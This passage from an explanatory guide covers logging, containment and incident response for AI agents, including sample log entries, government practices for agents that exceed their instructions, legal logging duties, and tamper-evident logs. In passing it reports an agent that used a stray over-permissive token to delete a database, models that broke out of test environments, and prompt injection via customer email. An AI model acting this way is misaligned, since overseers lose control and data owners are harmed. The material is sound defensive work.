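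The investigator also has to find out where the agent's information came from. In the discount case, Dana delegated authority to her agent, which delegated it to a sub-agent, but the instruction to open the file may have come from a sentence in the customer's email. If the log recorded only the delegation, a prompt injection would look like ordinary work.

The entries below are invented. A sub-agent has just opened a file that contains the discount limits for this customer.

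| | Complete entry | Entry if the agent borrows Dana's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | 1 December 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
| Who delegated the task | Dana | Missing (Dana appears as the person who acted) |
| Task | No. 118, "Answer this customer's question about renewal terms" | Missing |
| Agent | renewal-agent, with the versions of its model and instructions | Missing |
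| Sub-agent | file-finder, started by renewal-agent | Missing |
| Credential | Token 7C2: read this customer's files until 14:15 | Dana's login |
| Tool call and arguments | Read document: "Customer 4471, discount limits" | Read document: "Customer 4471, discount limits" |
| Text that prompted the call | Email 812, from the customer | Missing |
| Decision | Allowed | Allowed |
| Data returned | One page, with a fingerprint of its contents | Missing |

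The second entry would look the same if Dana had opened the file herself, so she might get the blame. The complete entry clears her, but it doesn't prove an attack. Email 812 could contain a planted instruction or just an ordinary question about discounts, and someone has to read it to find out. Dana may have deleted the email by then, so the company needs to keep a copy. Running the agent again is a poor substitute, since it may act differently the second time.

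No single system has all this information. The host has Dana's request, the authorization server has the token's scope, and the document system has a record of what it returned. The simplest way to connect these records is to put the same task number in every log. Matching entries by time is much less reliable. If an agent makes five calls a second and two systems' clocks can differ by up to two seconds either way, about 20 calls could match a single entry.

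The agent's own explanation, however fluent, is no replacement for these fields, for the same reason that the PocketOS confession was weak evidence.

### How many companies can audit their agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, Help Net Security, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said AI now makes and acts on some decisions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The article quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells software for containing attacks and may have paid for the survey.

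The article's summary describes the 70% as organisations that "let agents act without human sign-off", which sounds more drastic than their actual answer. A company that now lets AI close duplicate support tickets would count, even if a person still approves every payment. The question also covered AI in general, not just agents. Roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production system with nobody checking its work, which is a better guide to risky use.

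The 49% is probably too high. Respondents rated themselves, and 84% had already claimed visibility into how AI reaches their data and systems before they answered the narrower question about auditing every action. At least 35% therefore claimed visibility without being able to audit everything. If everyone answered both questions, at least 21% had also given AI new freedom without a full audit trail (70% + 51% − 100%).

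Only a quarter of respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least chosen option. Some of the others may have such a definition but rely more on other controls. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara attributes the low share to the difficulty of specifying what a new agent should be allowed to do. He says companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

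A good log makes the postponed job of narrowing an agent's permissions much easier. After three months of entries, a company can list the permissions the agent has used and review whether it needs the rest. Oso made the same comparison for people's accounts and found that 96% of their permissions went unused.

### Ten practices for rogue agents

In October 2026, after a summer in which several developers' models broke out of test environments, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on agents that exceed their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI, so the advice covers ordinary agents as well as hypothetical future ones.

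| Stage | Practice | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Access and containment |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Staff, drills and outside auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Logging |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Logging |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Logging |
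| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Containment |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Containment |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Reporting |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Reporting |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Reporting |

The first practice starts with least privilege and also includes limiting communication between agents, restricting network access to an approved list where possible, and building a way to stop an agent quickly. Organisations should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That assumption would have helped PocketOS, whose agent found an overly permissive token in an unrelated file.

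Under the second practice, organisations run drills, agree in advance how to score an incident's severity, and set up a channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour, since the victim may notice the problem first. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) adds that senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that companies shouldn't rely solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

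The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and said only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. But in a press release four days after the document came out, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. For a company like Dana's, the practices on access, evidence and shutdown are worth following, but it probably doesn't need to search for hidden copies of a model's weights.

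The definition of an "SI control incident" leaves out much of what could go wrong. It covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, so the PocketOS deletion would count. It excludes prompt injections because NIST, NSA and CISA treat the attacker's text as an instruction, so EchoLeak and the Pacman theft would fall under ordinary cyber-security rules. The press release refers more loosely to actions outside the user's intent, which could include both.

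During the first hour, a company often can't tell which kind of incident it has. To find out, it has to see the text the agent read before acting, so it may need the field for email 812 in the complete log entry to choose the right response plan. It is safer to stop the agent first and classify the incident later.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the NIST playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. It covers outside reports and coordination with affected parties, but the criticism is partly fair because voluntary practices can't oblige anyone to warn a victim promptly. Cloudflare learned of the Drift breach six days after its data was stolen, even though the theft was ordinary and the list of customers was known.

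### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's specific rules on logs apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Most are classed this way because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. Others are safety components of regulated products such as machinery. An agent isn't high-risk just because it acts by itself or can read a lot of data. Dana's renewal agent is almost certainly not high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably would be.

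The duties bind two groups:

- Providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, must build it to record events automatically throughout its life (Article 12). They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Article 19).
- Deployers, which use the system in their work, must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Article 26).

A company that builds and uses its own hiring agent has both sets of duties. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the retention period.

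The Act requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but for most uses it doesn't specify which fields they must include. A company could arguably comply with a log that leaves out the tool's arguments or the person who delegated the task, so the legal minimum is a poor guide to what an investigator needs logged.

The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Older guides give the original dates, so a company should check the Act's current text before relying on the extra time.

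Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for the most urgent cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is much more likely to apply to an ordinary leak. A company that controls personal data must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Where possible, the company must estimate how many people and records are involved.

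A log of the data returned greatly affects that estimate. In the earlier example, the renewal brief needed 60 records, but Dana's broad token gave access to 50,000. If her agent leaked data and the company couldn't tell which records the agent had read, it might have to treat all 50,000 as exposed.

Financial firms may also be asked who is accountable for the results of their AI. According to Nandakumara, regulators in Britain and Australia expect this to be a named person. He thinks it should be the business leader who approved the use, and that the head of security should be responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it.

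### The first hours of an incident

Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, says that many organisations have a tested plan for cyber incidents, but few have updated it for AI. Hengesbaugh is a lawyer who advises companies on data and cyber security, so the view is based on professional experience rather than a count of organisations.

AI Investigations, a website with playbooks for this work, sets out the order of steps for the first few hours. A company should judge whether the harm is still spreading, note when it became aware, and then "Cut the hands, not the brain". This means revoking the agent's credentials at the services it uses before doing anything to the agent itself, because if an attacker has copied a token, the copy will still work after the agent is stopped.

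The checklist then recommends suspending the agent's program instead of ending it, to preserve what is in its memory. Investigators should first save the evidence that will disappear soonest, beginning with the live session, then local files, the AI provider's logs and each tool's records. A provider may keep its logs for 30 days or less, so a company that waits a month to ask may find them deleted. The checklist also advises against asking the agent for its reasons at this stage, because the answer would contaminate the record.

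Revoking all access at once can also do harm. If several agents share a service account, revoking its credential stops all of them. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that a company that can't see how far an incident extends may suspend far more of its systems than necessary.

Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with incidents, recommends preparing a list of the accounts, keys and roles each AI system uses, a map of its data, and a decision tree for containment. The tree should show what staff can isolate without breaking production and the likely consequences of doing nothing. Dana's company could switch off renewal briefs for a day with little harm. A support agent that handles every refund would need a fallback, such as a few employees who can take over.

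### When the agent is faster than the staff

Audit logs record harm but don't prevent it. A perfect log entry for the PocketOS deletion would have identified the token at once, but the database would still have disappeared in nine seconds. The Binance attackers had taken most of $6.3 billion within about 40 minutes. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that intruders now use their own AI agents to work faster and attack more targets.

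Reading every audit log entry is impractical. If a company has 200 agents that each make 500 tool calls a day, checking all 100,000 entries at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours, a full day's work for about 35 people. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. Johnson reports that the president of METR told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is so much data.

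Random checks are unlikely to catch rare events. A reviewer who reads 1% of the entries has a 1% chance of seeing a particular bad one. Reviewers should instead read the entries for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as deletions, payments and messages to new outside addresses.

Automatic revocation is faster than relying on an employee to respond. A program monitors the log and withdraws the agent's credential when a call breaks a rule, for example if a renewal agent opens the payroll folder. Dana's broad token gave access to 50,000 records. An agent reading 100 a second would finish in just over eight minutes, so an employee who responds to an alert in 15 minutes would be too late. A program that cuts off access after five seconds would limit the loss to 500 records, or 1%.

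The cut-off has to work immediately, but revoking a token doesn't always do that. Some services check that a token is genuine and in date without checking with the authorization server whether it has been revoked. They keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, and even 15 minutes could be long enough to copy everything. The company then needs to block the agent at the service itself or at a gateway that all its requests pass through.

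Simple rules catch obvious violations, but many harmful calls look normal. Few published figures show how well monitors catch these in a company's own logs. One rough guide is Anthropic's checker for Claude Code, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment. The checker judged each command before it ran, so it could prevent the harm. A monitor that reads the log afterwards could be just as accurate and still be too late to stop a deletion.

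False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose ten of the 100,000 daily calls are dangerous, and a monitor catches 89% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (the 0.1% is invented). It would raise about nine correct alarms and 100 false ones a day. If every alarm revoked a credential, the company would interrupt 100 legitimate jobs a day, and someone would soon switch the monitor off.

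A graded response is more practical. The program could immediately block deletions and outgoing messages, since these are the hardest to undo, and let the agent keep reading while a person checks. The agent could then see more data during the session but not send it out. If the agent has reached something it should never read, such as the payroll folder, the program should withdraw all access. An attacker may also trigger alarms on purpose to shut down a company's agents, which is another reason to have a fallback for important work.

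### Protecting the log from changes

An intruder has a reason to alter the log. The Drift attacker deleted an export job at Cloudflare, and the company could reconstruct the theft only because other logs survived. An agent with write access to its own records can do similar damage, so the log should be kept in a separate account where neither the agent nor its host can change it.

Write-once storage refuses to alter or delete an entry until a set date, even for an administrator. A hash chain makes changes visible instead of preventing them. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. The log calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

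fingerprint *n* = hash(fingerprint *n* − 1, entry *n*)

If someone changes entry 500 in a log of 1,000, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the 500 after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the company has to copy the latest fingerprint to another system regularly. If it does this every five minutes, the intruder can rewrite only the entries made since the last copy without being detected. But a fast agent can do a lot in five minutes, so it is better to send each entry to a separate account as soon as it is written.

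Both methods protect an entry only after a system has written it. If an intruder takes over the host and makes it falsely record that Dana approved a payment, the storage will preserve that false entry. Investigators should compare the host's log with those of the mail, document and payment systems, which the intruder may not control.

### Sensitive contents and the cost of keeping them

The complete entry about the discount file is useful partly because it leads to the email and the page the agent read. But a log that stores the full text of every email, contract and customer record becomes a second copy of the company's most sensitive data, so a thief who gets into it might not need to attack the original systems. Credentials can also end up in the log, as they did in Cloudflare's support cases.

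A company can reduce this risk by storing the log entries and the contents separately. The main log records the task, agent, credential, call and a fingerprint of the data. A program removes any credentials from the contents, then puts them in an encrypted store that few people can open and that deletes them sooner than the main log deletes its entries. Investigators can use the fingerprint to check whether a file they find elsewhere is the one the agent read.

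The fingerprint also needs a secret key. Without one, anyone could work out a whole-number discount between 0% and 100% by calculating the fingerprints of all 101 possible values and seeing which one matches.

This separation also makes it easier to use write-once storage while complying with data protection law, which limits how long a company may keep personal data. The company can lock the entries for a year and delete the contents after six months. The entries still contain names such as Dana's, so they need a deletion date too.

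Full contents also take up much more space. If an entry is 2 kilobytes and the contents add 198 kilobytes, 100,000 daily calls produce 0.2 gigabytes of entries, or 20 gigabytes with the contents. At an invented price of $3 a gigabyte to load the data and keep it searchable, six months of entries would cost about $110, or about $11,000 with the contents. A company with 200 agents can probably afford the larger amount, which is far less than the salaries of 35 people to read the log.

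Thirty days of logs would not have been enough to cover several of the attacks described earlier. Salesloft's intruder got in during March 2025 and stole the Salesforce data in August. Binance's attackers infected the first engineer's computer in June 2026 and took the money at the end of October. Six months of logs would have covered both attacks from the beginning, if the companies had recorded the right events.
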